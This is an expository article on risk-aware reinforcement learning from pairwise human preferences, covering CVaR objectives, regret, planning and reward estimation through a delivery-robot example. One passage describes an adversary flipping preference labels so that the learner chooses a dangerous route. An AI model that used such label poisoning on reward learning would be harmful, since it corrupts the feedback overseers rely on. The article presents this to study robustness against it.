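# Risk-aware reinforcement learning from pairwise preferences, and its guarantees when human feedback is unreliable

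## Learning from comparisons and caring about bad outcomes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Usually a designer specifies the reward beforehand, and the learner looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible on average. Risk-aware reinforcement learning from pairwise preferences differs in two ways. People supply the reward indirectly, by saying which of two courses of behaviour they prefer, and the learner aims to do well in its worst cases, because a good average can hide them. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of language models whose answers harm only a minority of users. Training that lowers the average harm may do little for that minority.

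### A robot with two routes

A robot, for example, carries parcels from a depot to a customer's door. It can cut through a loading yard, which takes three steps, or go round by the street, which takes four. It earns 6 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point for each step. On one yard trip in twenty, it runs into somebody and loses another 10 points, but still delivers the parcel.

Theorists call this an episodic Markov decision process. It consists of S states (the situations the robot can be in), A actions (the directions it can take), a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. One delivery is an episode of H steps. Here H is 4, and a robot that arrives early waits at the door without penalty. The learner goes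 through K episodes, one after another.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and its return is its total reward. The same policy can produce different trajectories. For example, "take the yard" gives a return of 3 on 95% of trips and −7 on the other 5%, while "take the street" gives 2 every time.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

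The 10 points for a collision were arbitrary, and a real operator would have to guess whether the right figure was 10 or 40. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes the general case with robots that clean tables or scramble eggs. Nobody knows how to define either job as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. The researchers instead showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer, and the experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

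There is some direct evidence that comparing is easier than scoring. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Some workers gave numbers, and others only said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into orderings to compare error rates. Direct comparisons had lower error and took less time in all seven tasks. Their error rate was 17% for distances between cities, against 46% for scores, and 40% for counting spelling mistakes, also against 46%. Two of the tasks had no right answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers.

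A comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a score out of 100 can carry several. Researchers still disagree about which to collect. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published findings, with one named exception, favour comparisons, but also that comparisons take more effort per answer, that ratings are far more abundant, and that a mixture can beat either alone. In a user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants generally did not find ratings hard to give, so the claim that people cannot give scores is too strong. The better argument for comparisons is that they need no common scale. Two operators who would score a collision at 10 and at 40 will still agree about which of two runs was worse.

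### From answers to returns

To learn anything from "this run was better", one needs an assumption about how answers depend on returns. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two trajectories have returns R and R′, a person prefers the one with return R with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(R − R′))).

If two options have equal returns, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the option with the higher return a chance of about 73%, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the same model in terms of odds. Every item has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If strength is e raised to the return, each extra point of return multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Elo ratings in chess use the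 same idea, as Christiano and colleagues note. The link function turns a difference in return into a probability, and in the Bradley-Terry model it is the logistic function.

The model already allows for random error. When someone compares a clean yard run (3) with a street run (2), it predicts that 27% of the answers, or labels, will name the worse run. But its predicted error rate falls towards zero as the difference between the runs grows, so it doesn't account for a person who makes mistakes on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random on 10% of questions, which keeps the error rate at 5% or more however large the difference.

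The randomness in the judge's answers is useful because a judge who never erred would reveal only which of two runs was better. To decide whether a gamble is worth taking, a learner also needs to know how much better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows the problem in a simulated delivery task. Some squares of a map give a 50% chance of a prize and a 50% chance of a loss, and another gives a safe 50 points. With error-free answers that followed total reward, the learned behaviour was near optimal in all ten tasks in two of the four settings. It was near optimal in none of the tasks in the other two settings, where the prize or the loss was 1,000 points, probably because the answers didn't show how much better one run was than the other.

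Noisy answers do not solve this for very large differences. A collision run and a street run differ by 9 points, so a Bradley-Terry judge prefers the collision about once in 8,000 answers. If the collision penalty were 20 points instead of 10, the judge would prefer it less than once in 100 million answers. In any realistic amount of data, both rates look like zero. A learner that has only this pair to go on can quickly find out that a collision is bad and still have very little idea how bad.

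Counting answers also doesn't settle which route to take. Someone who compares randomly drawn yard runs with street runs will prefer the yard about 69% of the time, because most yard runs are clean. The learner has to infer the returns from the answers, and then somebody has to decide how to treat a distribution that contains a few very bad returns.

### The worst tenth of deliveries

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. If α = 0.1 and five of a hundred yard trips end in collisions, the worst ten trips are the five collisions at −7 and five clean trips at 3, which average −2. Every street trip returns 2, so the worst ten also average 2. The yard therefore has a higher mean than the street (2.5 against 2) but a lower CVaR (−2 against 2).

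| Level α | Yard | Street |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | −7 | 2 |

The two routes tie at α = 0.5, so setting α above or below 0.5 in effect chooses between them, even when a paper treats α as given. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst outcome.

There is also a formula, which Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use as the definition. For a random return X, CVaR at level α is the largest value, over all thresholds b, of

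b − (1/α) · E[(b − X)⁺],

where (b − X)⁺ is the amount by which X falls short of b, or zero if it does not. For the yard the best threshold is 3. A collision falls short of it by 10 and happens 5% of the time, so the expected shortfall is 0.5. Dividing by 0.1 gives 5, and 3 − 5 = −2, as before. The formula looks like a detour, but it replaces a statement about the worst tenth with an ordinary average, and averages are what planning algorithms can handle. All of this applies CVaR once, to the return of the whole trajectory (static CVaR). Nested CVaR applies it again at every step and can rank policies differently.

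Besides the caution built into the planner, people's own caution can affect their labels. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, with simulated judges who compared actions that each had a spread of possible outcomes. Some judges followed cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people overweight rare events and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. A learner that modelled these judges as comparing average outcomes did not catch up as the comparisons accumulated, while a learner with the matching model kept improving. The simpler learner did better when the judges did compare averages. The study used no human judges, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

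Zhao and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that people compare finished trajectories and respond only to the return. Under that assumption, people judge a clean yard run only by its return of 3. But a human judge might rate it lower after noticing how close the robot came to a forklift. The label would then already reflect some caution, and a CVaR planner would add more.

### What regret measures

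In every episode the learner commits to a policy. Take the value of the best policy, subtract the value of the policy used, and add up these gaps over all K episodes: the total is the regret. "Value" means whichever objective the designer chose. With CVaR at 0.1, every episode on the yard policy adds 2 − (−2) = 4, whether or not the robot hit anyone that day. With the mean as the objective, the yard adds nothing and every street episode adds 0.5. (In the setup of Zhao and colleagues the learner runs two policies per episode, and both gaps count.)

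A learner that starts out ignorant will usually spend some episodes on inferior policies and so incur some regret. The main concern is how fast that regret grows. A robot that always takes the yard has a CVaR regret of 4K after K episodes, so its average regret per episode stays at 4. If regret grows only like √K, the average shrinks like 1/√K, and a hundred times as many episodes reduces it to a tenth. The average eventually approaches zero whenever regret grows more slowly than K. *Open Problem* (2024), a paper on regret bounds for a different class of methods, gives the usual name for such learners, "no-regret" algorithms, although their total regret can be large.

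A bound on CVaR regret limits how long the robot keeps using a bad policy, but it doesn't rule out injuries while the robot learns. In the delivery example, a total regret of 400 means 100 episodes on the yard policy, with about five collisions. Wang and colleagues' claim that low CVaR regret guarantees safe exploration therefore holds only in a loose sense.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Papers in this area use "uncertainty" for several different things, and those that use CVaR don't all apply it to the same one. The standard terms do little to distinguish them. *RewardUQ* (2026), on reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, follows convention in calling lack of knowledge "epistemic" and irreducible randomness "aleatoric", but it attributes all the irreducible randomness to the person's answer. This leaves out randomness in what happens, such as the one-in-twenty collision, which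 is the main concern in risk-sensitive planning.

The robot's actions have random outcomes, governed by the transition probabilities. No amount of data removes this randomness, and static CVaR is a way to choose between policies despite it. A learner may also not know the probability of a collision, but more trips will reduce that ignorance.

The learned reward is uncertain because the learner fits returns to a limited number of answers. The answers might show, for example, only that the penalty for a collision is between 4 and 40, when a known reward would put it at 10. This uncertainty normally shrinks as informative answers come in. Theorists track it with a confidence set, the set of reward models still compatible with the data. A tail objective magnifies the uncertainty. Each point of error in the collision penalty moves the yard's mean by 0.05 and its CVaR at level 0.1 by 0.5, ten times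 as much. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) attributes this to CVaR's ability to give a bad trajectory up to 1/α times its ordinary weight.

Wrong labels enter earlier still, when somebody records an answer, and their effect depends heavily on whether they are accidental. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 yard trips, about 50 of which end in a collision, and a person compares each trip with the street run. If the person slips on 5% of the collision comparisons and the learner treats every answer as correct, the fitted difference between collision and street shrinks from 9 points to about 3. The yard's estimated CVaR at 0.1 rises from −2 to about 1, still below the street's 2, so the robot stays out of the yard. Now suppose an adversary reverses 25 of those 50 answers. Collision runs then look exactly as good as street runs, the yard's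 estimated CVaR rises to 2.5, and the robot chooses the yard because of 25 false answers in 1,000. The adversary in Ni and Lai is of this sort. It sees each true answer before deciding whether to flip it, up to a fixed number of flips.

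## Choosing a risk measure and planning for it

A designer has to specify the robot's objective before anyone can compute a policy. "CVaR at 0.1" is an incomplete specification because the measure could be static or nested, and the two need different planning methods.

### Two formulas for CVaR and a wider family

In the threshold formula from the delivery example, the best threshold b is the α-quantile of the return, also called the value at risk. It roughly separates the worst fraction α of trips from the rest. When only finitely many returns are possible, one of them is always a best threshold, so it is enough to try each one.

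Maximising the quantile itself would be a mistake here. At α = 0.1 the yard's quantile is 3, because 95% of trips are clean, so the yard would rank above the street even if the penalty for a collision were 10,000 points. CVaR subtracts the average shortfall below the threshold, so it depends on how bad the worst trips are.

Ni and Lai also use an equivalent dual form:

CVaR(X) = min over q of E[q · X], where 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/α and E[q] = 1.

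Here q assigns a weight to each outcome, as if chosen by an opponent who can make bad outcomes count for more, as long as no weight exceeds 1/α and the weights average 1. For the yard at α = 0.1, the opponent gives collisions the maximum weight of 10, so they make up half of the total weight instead of 5%. The result is 0.5 × (−7) + 0.5 × 3 = −2, as before. The yard's CVaR is therefore the mean return it would have if the robot hit somebody on half of its trips. Wang and colleagues cite a general version of this result by Chow and others (2015), which shows that the CVaR of the return equals its mean under the worst transition probabilities in a certain set.

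CVaR belongs to a larger family of objectives, for which Zhao and colleagues prove their results:

Φ(X) = ∫ F⁻¹(u) dG(u), with u running from 0 to 1.

F⁻¹(u) is the return at quantile u, and G is a weighting function with G(0) = 0 and G(1) = 1. The steeper G is at u, the more weight the return at that quantile gets. For the mean, G(u) = u. For CVaR, G rises with slope 1/α until it reaches 1 at u = α, then stays flat. For an objective that is half mean and half CVaR at α = 0.1, G has slope 5.5 over the worst tenth of returns and 0.5 elsewhere. Under this objective, the yard scores 0.25 and the street scores 2.

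The proofs require G to be Lipschitz, meaning its slope never exceeds some constant L_G. This constant is 1 for the mean and 1/α for CVaR. Value at risk does not meet the requirement, because it puts all its weight on one quantile, which makes G jump. L_G limits how much an error in the probabilities can change the objective. If the true chance of a collision is 6% instead of 5%, the yard's mean drops by 0.1, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 drops by 1, from −2 to −3.

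An objective with a large L_G is not necessarily cautious. One that averages only the best tenth of trips also belongs to the family and has L_G = 10. Designers who want caution should use only spectral risk measures, which never give a better outcome more weight than a worse one. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of risk in optimal control, notes that a spectral measure can be written as an integral over CVaR at different levels, so CVaR is the basic building block of these measures.

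### Once per trip or at every step

Static CVaR needs only the distribution of returns. To compute nested CVaR, one starts from the last step and works backwards. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, define the value of a state under a policy as

V_h(s) = r_h(s, a) + CVaR over next states s′ of V_{h+1}(s′),

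where a is the action that the policy picks in s, and the value after the last step is zero. At α = 1 this is the ordinary recursion for the mean.

The two measures can differ even when two policies have the same distribution of returns. Suppose that after one random step the robot is in state L with probability 1/4 or in state R with probability 3/4. Under policy A, L leads to a return of 0 and R to a return of 1. Under policy B, L leads to 1, while R leads to 0 with probability 1/3 and to 1 with probability 2/3. Both policies return 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the worst half of outcomes is equal parts 0 and 1, so static CVaR is 0.5 for both.

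The nested CVaR calculation starts with the values of L and R. Under A, these are 0 and 1, and the worst half of the first step again averages 0.5. Under B, L is worth 1. The worst half of the outcomes in R is made up of a third at 0 and a sixth at 1, so R is worth their average, 1/3. The worst half of the first step now lies entirely in R, so the nested CVaR of B is also 1/3.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
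|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Static CVaR at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nested CVaR at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

The policies differ only in when the bad luck occurs. Under A, the first step determines the outcome, while under B, a robot in R still faces a gamble. Nested CVaR evaluates that gamble pessimistically, then does the same for the step that led to it. In the dual formula, static CVaR lets the imaginary opponent multiply the probability of any whole trajectory by at most 1/α, whereas nested CVaR lets it multiply the probability of each outcome by up to 1/α at every random step.

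Nested CVaR applies the risk level α afresh at each step, so its caution compounds. Suppose a robot's trip crosses three aisles, each with an independent 10% chance of a collision that loses 10 points. The average loss is 3 points. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 is 12.9, while nested CVaR at the same level is 30, the loss from a collision in every aisle, which happens on only one trip in a thousand. If an engineer models all three crossings as a single step, nested CVaR also falls to 12.9, although the risks are the same. The meaning of α = 0.1 under nested CVaR therefore depends on how long a step is.

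Nested CVaR is often "more conservative" than static CVaR, as Wang and colleagues describe it, but not for every policy. At α = 0.5, suppose the first step leads to state L or R with equal probability. L always returns 1, while R returns 0 a fifth of the time and 10 otherwise. The nested CVaR of R is 6, so the worst half of the first step is L and the policy scores 1. Static CVaR averages the worst half of all final outcomes, including the zeros in R, which gives a lower score of 0.8. A designer who uses nested CVaR as a safe substitute for static CVaR can therefore overlook rare disasters in states that look good overall.

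### What the objective may depend on

Comparisons between whole trips don't reveal which step earned the points. The street trip loses 1 point on each of four steps and gains 6 for the delivery. A reward that gave 0.5 points at each step would have the same total of 2, so no number of these comparisons could distinguish the two rewards. An objective such as "the average of the worst single step" would be −1 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second, so the comparisons can't determine it.

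Zhao and colleagues therefore require a risk measure that depends only on whole-trajectory rewards and the transition probabilities, so its value stays the same however each trajectory's reward is divided among its steps. They prove that static and nested quantile objectives both qualify. The static case follows almost immediately, because the distribution of total returns doesn't depend on how the totals are divided.

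The proof for the nested case uses induction. It treats the problem as a tree, so that each node has exactly one history and the reward earned so far is a fixed number there. A second recursion gives the whole trajectory's reward at the end and none before. At the last step, its value equals the ordinary nested value plus the reward so far. If this holds at step h + 1, it also holds at step h, because adding a fixed number (here, the reward so far) to every outcome adds the same number to Φ. The reward so far is zero at the start, so the two recursions agree there.

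By this lemma, every set of step rewards with the same trajectory totals gives the same nested value. This also applies to one of the paper's own criticisms. Zhao and colleagues object that Chen and colleagues estimate a reward for each step when many different step rewards fit the same comparisons, but this ambiguity does not affect the objective as long as rewards add up over steps.

The requirement also appears in a looser wording, that two trajectories with equal reward should "contribute equally" to the measure. Nested CVaR doesn't meet this requirement, because under policy B in the example above, a return of 1 gets weight 0 if the path goes through L and weight 2/3 if it goes through R. People who judge trips only by their return would give the same pattern of answers about A and B. A learner that prefers A therefore does so because the designer chose nested CVaR and the learner can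 see the states, not because of the human answers.

### Which reward errors leave the ranking unchanged

Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the reward. If every return rises by 100, the differences between returns stay the same, and so do the answers. This doesn't change how CVaR ranks policies, because CVaR(X + c) = CVaR(X) + c for any constant c, so every policy's CVaR rises by the same amount. The same is true of nested CVaR and the whole quantile family. Ni and Lai use this property. Their learner compares every trip with one fixed reference trajectory and estimates only how much better or worse each trip is. The gaps between policies are the same as with the true returns.

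Multiplying all returns by a positive constant doesn't change how policies rank by CVaR, but unlike adding a constant, it changes the units of regret. For any positive c, CVaR(cX) = c · CVaR(X), so doubling all returns doubles every policy's CVaR. A learner makes this kind of error if it assumes a Bradley-Terry judge with the standard slope when the real judge is twice as consistent. It then estimates every difference at double its true size but still picks the right policy. Under the entropic risk measure, which uses an exponential utility, adding a constant to all returns also preserves the ranking, but rescaling them may not, so a wrong guess about the judge's consistency can change the chosen policy.

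Comparisons alone leave the zero point of a learned reward arbitrary, so a rule such as "CVaR must stay above 0" is meaningless. The rule can instead use a reference trip, as in "the worst tenth of trips must average at least as much as the reference trip", because moving the zero point shifts both sides equally.

A nonlinear change to the scale, however, can change the robot's choice even when it preserves the order of outcomes. If a learner correctly ranks a clean yard run above the street and the street above a collision, but values the collision at 1.5 instead of −7, the yard's CVaR at 0.1 becomes 2.25. This is higher than the street's 2, so the robot takes the yard.

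If people compare only trips that share a starting point, their answers may not determine which policy has the higher static CVaR over all trips. Suppose half of the trips start at a north depot and half at a south depot. An uneven policy returns 3 from the north and 0 from the south, while a steady policy returns 1 from both. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is 0 for the uneven policy and 1 for the steady one. Adding 10 to the return of every trip from the south changes none of the answers, but the CVaR becomes 3 for the uneven policy and still equals 1 for the steady one. The uneven policy's mean return is half a point higher in both cases. Ni and Lai avoid the issue by giving every episode the same starting state, and Chen and colleagues avoid it by evaluating each policy separately for each episode's starting state. A designer who wants one CVaR across all starting points needs some comparisons between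 trips that start at different points.

### Planning for static CVaR

When the reward and transition probabilities are known, a planner can maximize the mean return by working backwards from the last step and finding the best action in each state. This method fails for static CVaR because whether an outcome belongs to the worst tenth depends on what the robot earned earlier, which can't be determined from the robot's location alone.

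A variation on the delivery example, in which the robot loads the parcel before setting off, shows the difficulty. Loading goes well on 60% of trips and earns 10 points. On the remaining 40%, it earns nothing. Either way, the robot then chooses between the yard and the street at the same gate. In this example, α = 0.5.

| After good loading | After bad loading | Static CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
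| Street | Street | 4.0 |
| Yard | Yard | 4.0 |
| Yard | Street | 3.6 |
| Street | Yard | 4.4 |

The best rule depends on how the loading went, so no rule that looks only at the robot's location can match it.

The remedy is to add the missing information to the state. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* traces this idea back at least to a 1977 paper, and Bäuerle and Ott worked it out for CVaR in 2011. Wang and colleagues give a version for fixed-length episodes that starts by reordering the threshold formula. The best achievable CVaR is the maximum of b − (1/α) · E[(b − X)⁺] over policies and thresholds. For a fixed b, the policy affects only the expected shortfall, so one can first find the smallest expected shortfall for every b and then choose the best b. Minimising the expected shortfall is an ordinary problem of optimising an average, which standard methods can solve.

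The planner treats b as a budget. The robot starts with budget b, and each reward r reduces it to b − r. Negative rewards increase it. When the episode ends, whatever remains above zero is the shortfall. This gives a backward recursion over pairs of state and remaining budget:

V_{H+1}(s, b) = b⁺,

V_h(s, b) = min over actions a of E[V_{h+1}(s′, b − r)].

The last step is to pick the starting budget b that maximises b − V_1(s_1, b)/α, where s_1 is the starting state. The robot then follows the recorded actions and keeps track of its remaining budget.

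In the loading example with a starting budget of 12, all 12 points remain after bad loading. The street then leaves a shortfall of 10 and the yard leaves 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 19 = 9.5 on average, so the yard is better. After good loading, only 2 points remain. The street covers them exactly and the yard leaves an average shortfall of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so the street is better. Taking the better option in each case gives an expected shortfall of 0.4 × 9.5 = 3.8, and 12 − 3.8/0.5 = 4.4.

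| Starting budget | After bad loading | After good loading | Expected shortfall | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Street | Either | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Yard | Either | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | Yard | Street | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 13 | Yard | Yard | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The only other possible return is −7, and a budget of −7 gives a value of −7, so 12 is the best budget. Because the best actions change with the budget, the quantity to maximise need not be concave. A hill-climbing search can stop at a local maximum, so the planner has to check every candidate budget.

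Wang and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, a deterministic rule based on the state and remaining budget does as well as any rule based on the complete history. Ni and Lai point out that randomising between actions doesn't help, because the expected shortfall is linear in the action probabilities.

But a safety reviewer may not like that static CVaR makes the robot careful when it has something to lose and indifferent to risk after a bad start. After bad loading, the robot is so far behind that every possible outcome falls short of the budget. It can then do no better than raise its average, so it takes the yard and risks a collision.

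The same device appears under other names. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracks the accumulated cost instead of the remaining budget, for a general class of static risk measures. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) tracks a "remaining goal" to plan for value at risk. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) adds the budget to a setting with more complicated states and searches for a policy and a starting budget together. If rewards are discounted, the planner must also divide the tracked amount by the discount factor at each step, as in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026).

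When the robot learns from comparisons, it never observes its rewards, so it can't subtract them from its budget. Ni and Lai have it subtract its current estimate of each step's reward instead. An error in the estimate therefore distorts both the planner's evaluation of the policies and the budget the robot tracks during the trip.

### Planning for nested CVaR, and for rewards that do not add up

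For nested CVaR, a planner can work with the original states. For each state and action, it sorts the possible next states by value, averages the worst fraction α of them, and adds the immediate reward. It then keeps the best action and moves back one step. In the loading example with α = 0.5, yard and street are both worth 2 at the gate however the loading went, so the robot doesn't need to keep track of the loading result. The whole trip is worth 4.0.

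All of this relies on rewards that add up over steps. Zhao and colleagues allow more general rewards by describing each complete trajectory with a known list of features and defining its reward as a weighted sum of those features. For example, an operator might tolerate a robot that blocks a gate once but object strongly if it blocks the same gate twice, a preference that a fixed penalty per blockage cannot express.

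In such cases the planner replaces states with histories and computes the reward X of each possible complete trajectory. For nested CVaR, it then works backward, and at each history it takes the CVaR over the possible next states and picks the best action. For static CVaR, it fixes a threshold b, computes the shortfall (b − X)⁺ for each trajectory, and works backward, picking the actions that minimise the average shortfall. It repeats this for other thresholds and compares the results. The planner doesn't have to reduce a budget along the way, because the full history is enough to compute the reward.

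The paper's appendix prints a maximum over actions in the static recursion, where the threshold formula requires a minimum. This is presumably a mistake, and implementing it as printed would select the policy with the largest shortfall.

### The cost of planning and the exact-planner assumption

The budget can take any value in an interval, so a computer has to work with a grid. Wang and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and round each reward up to a multiple of η, which keeps budgets on the grid too. Replanning in every episode takes time of order S²AHK/η² over K episodes. One factor of 1/η comes from the number of possible budgets and the other from the number of possible rewards. They set η to 1/√K so that the total rounding error grows no faster than √K, which makes the running time of order S²AHK². With 20 states, 4 actions, 4 steps and 10,000 episodes, this is about 640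 billion basic operations, ignoring constants. That is feasible, but doubling the number of episodes quadruples the work.

For nested CVaR with a modest number of states, the best threshold at each step is always the value of some next state, so no grid is necessary. Chen and colleagues need a grid because they allow very large state spaces and describe the transition probabilities with features. They search over multiples of a small number ε and prove that this changes each CVaR by at most 2ε. Their total computing time also grows with K².

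Tracking full histories takes far more memory than tracking a budget. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are about 10 million possible trajectories of 4 steps and more than 10¹⁸ of 10 steps. A budget grid with 100 points would need only about 2,000 entries per step in either case. A designer who knows what the features depend on can often track less than the full history, such as the number of times the robot has blocked each gate, but must work out what to track for each problem.

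Zhao and colleagues assume that the learner has an algorithm that returns the optimal policy for any known model, and they cite the history recursion as proof that one exists. The recursion does provide such an algorithm, but its running time grows exponentially with H. Their small test problem, with 4 states, 3 actions and 6 steps, already has almost a million trajectories.

Their algorithm also needs more than a planner for one known model. In each episode it has to find every policy that could still be optimal under some model in the confidence set, and then the pair whose values could differ most. The paper describes RA-PbRL as computationally efficient, which seems too generous, and lists reducing the computational complexity as future work. For a simulated cheetah with continuous states, the researchers replaced the exact search with gradient descent on linear functions, so the theory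 doesn't cover that experiment.

Rewards are additive in Ni and Lai's setting, so their algorithm can plan with budgets instead of histories. But in every episode it has to choose a reward estimate, a starting budget and a policy together, which is harder than planning for a single known reward.

With approximate planners, the budget construction restricts the kinds of function a learner can use and makes its training signal sparse, according to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. Practitioners often resort to capping the rewards or using a specially designed schedule of risk levels.

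### The case for each measure

Static CVaR is easier to explain and check than nested measures. An operator can log a thousand deliveries, average the worst hundred and compare the result with what the designer promised. The result doesn't depend on how an engineer divided the trip into steps, or on when during the trip something went wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this its main advantage, and say that nested measures are hard to interpret and can give different values to identical distributions of returns.

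Nested CVaR has a use because people may care about risk in the middle of an episode. Chen and colleagues want to control risk tightly at every step, and mention clinical treatment planning as one application. A patient who has responded badly to the first drug would be unlikely to accept a doctor who now gambles because the case is already among the worst tenth. Under nested CVaR, a bad start does not justify gambling, because the plan from any state onward is the one that a planner starting there with the same α would choose. Under static CVaR, a planner that restarts midway with a fresh α can contradict the original plan, so the robot must carry its old budget forward.

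The drawback of nested CVaR is the compounding described above, and its known regret bounds also worsen rapidly as episodes get longer. For deliveries, where the operator answers for a year's record of finished trips, static CVaR seems the natural choice, perhaps with a separate rule against entering the yard after a bad start. Nested CVaR makes more sense when episodes are short, steps correspond to real decisions, and someone must be able to defend each decision on its own.

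## Estimating the reward from comparisons

Planning requires a reward for every trip, so a learner that has only comparisons must estimate the rewards from them. It must also bound the error in these estimates, because a tail objective can magnify it.

### A linear model of the reward

The standard approach describes each trajectory by d numerical features and assumes that its return is a weighted sum of them. The learner is given the features and must estimate the weights, which form a vector θ. Three features are enough for the delivery robot: parcels delivered, steps taken and collisions. Their true weights are θ = (6, −1, −10).

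A comparison depends only on z, the difference between the two trips' features. A yard trip without a collision takes one fewer step than a street trip, so z = (0, −1, 0) and the difference in return is z · θ = 1. With a collision, z = (0, −1, 1) and the difference is −9. The judge prefers the yard trip with probability σ(z · θ), where σ is the link function.

All these trips deliver the parcel, so the first entry of z is always zero and the learner cannot tell from the answers how much a delivery is worth. It can still choose between the yard and the street, because both routes deliver the parcel.

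### The likelihood estimator

Let the label O be 1 if the judge prefers the new trip and 0 otherwise. Under the logistic link, the negative log-likelihood of one label simplifies to log(1 + exp(z · θ)) − O · (z · θ). The estimator in Ni and Lai, when nobody tampers with the labels, adds these terms over all past comparisons, adds a penalty on large weights, and picks the permitted θ that minimises

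(λ/2) · ‖θ‖² + Σ [log(1 + exp(z_i · θ)) − O_i · (z_i · θ)].

Here λ is a small positive constant and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The expression is convex, so it has a single minimum, and unless that minimum lies on the edge of the permitted range it satisfies

λθ + Σ (σ(z_i · θ) − O_i) · z_i = 0.

Without the penalty, the fitted weights would make the predicted preference rates match the observed ones. If judges preferred clean yard trips over the street 73% of the time, the fitted difference in reward would be 1.

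The penalty matters most for rare, very bad trips. Suppose people compare 50 collision trips with the street and never prefer the collision. Without a penalty, the fitted reward difference would go to minus infinity. If that difference is the only unknown weight, λ = 1 gives −2.8 and λ = 0.01 gives −6.6, when the truth is −9. The designer's choice of λ therefore strongly affects the estimated reward of a collision. At α = 0.1 the robot takes the street with either λ, because the yard is worse whenever the reward of a collision is more than 1 point below that of the street.

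For other links, Ni and Lai replace log(1 + exp(·)) with any function whose derivative is σ. The result is no longer a likelihood, but the equation above still holds. The proof requires only that equation (or its version at the boundary) and a lower bound on the slope of σ.

### The confidence set

The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂. It contains every permitted θ with

‖θ − θ̂‖_M ≤ β, where M = λI + κ Σ z_i z_iᵀ.

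The notation ‖x‖_M means √(xᵀMx), I is the identity matrix, and κ is the slope bound, the smallest slope of σ over the differences that can occur. M grows in directions the comparisons cover, so the ellipsoid is narrow in those directions and wide in others. M stays at λ in the direction of the delivery weight, so the set does not rule out any value of that weight.

With uncorrupted labels, the radius is

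β = √λ · B + (1/√κ) · √(2 log(√(det M / det λI) / δ)),

where B is an upper limit on the length of θ, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and the features are scaled so that z has length at most 1. (An adversary who flips labels adds a third term.)

To derive it, let e = θ̂ − θ* be the error, with θ* the true weights, and let g be the gradient of the objective at θ*. Each comparison adds curvature σ′ · z zᵀ, and σ′ is at least κ, so the objective curves upwards at least as strongly as M. Since θ̂ minimises it, this gives

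‖e‖²_M ≤ −g · e ≤ ‖g‖_{M⁻¹} · ‖e‖_M,

and therefore ‖e‖_M ≤ ‖g‖_{M⁻¹}. In words, a strongly curved function can't have its minimum far from a point where its gradient is small.

The gradient at the true weights has two parts. The penalty contributes the bias term, λθ*, whose size in this norm is at most √λ · B. The rest is the noise term, the sum of the labels' random deviations from their probabilities, each multiplied by its z. An inequality that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved for linear bandits in 2011 bounds the noise term in all episodes simultaneously, even though earlier answers influence which trip comes next. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights stay inside the set for the whole run.

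### How much one comparison reveals

The slope of the link function determines how much an answer reveals about the size of the gap between two returns. Where the function is nearly flat, gaps of very different sizes produce nearly the same answer probabilities.

| Difference in return | Better trip preferred | Logistic slope | 1/slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 60 |
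| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 5 | 80 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 10 | 150 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 | 2,300 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 0.00012 | 8,100 | 125,000 |

The last column gives the number of independent answers needed to estimate the difference to within half a point at 95% confidence, using the usual large-sample approximation.

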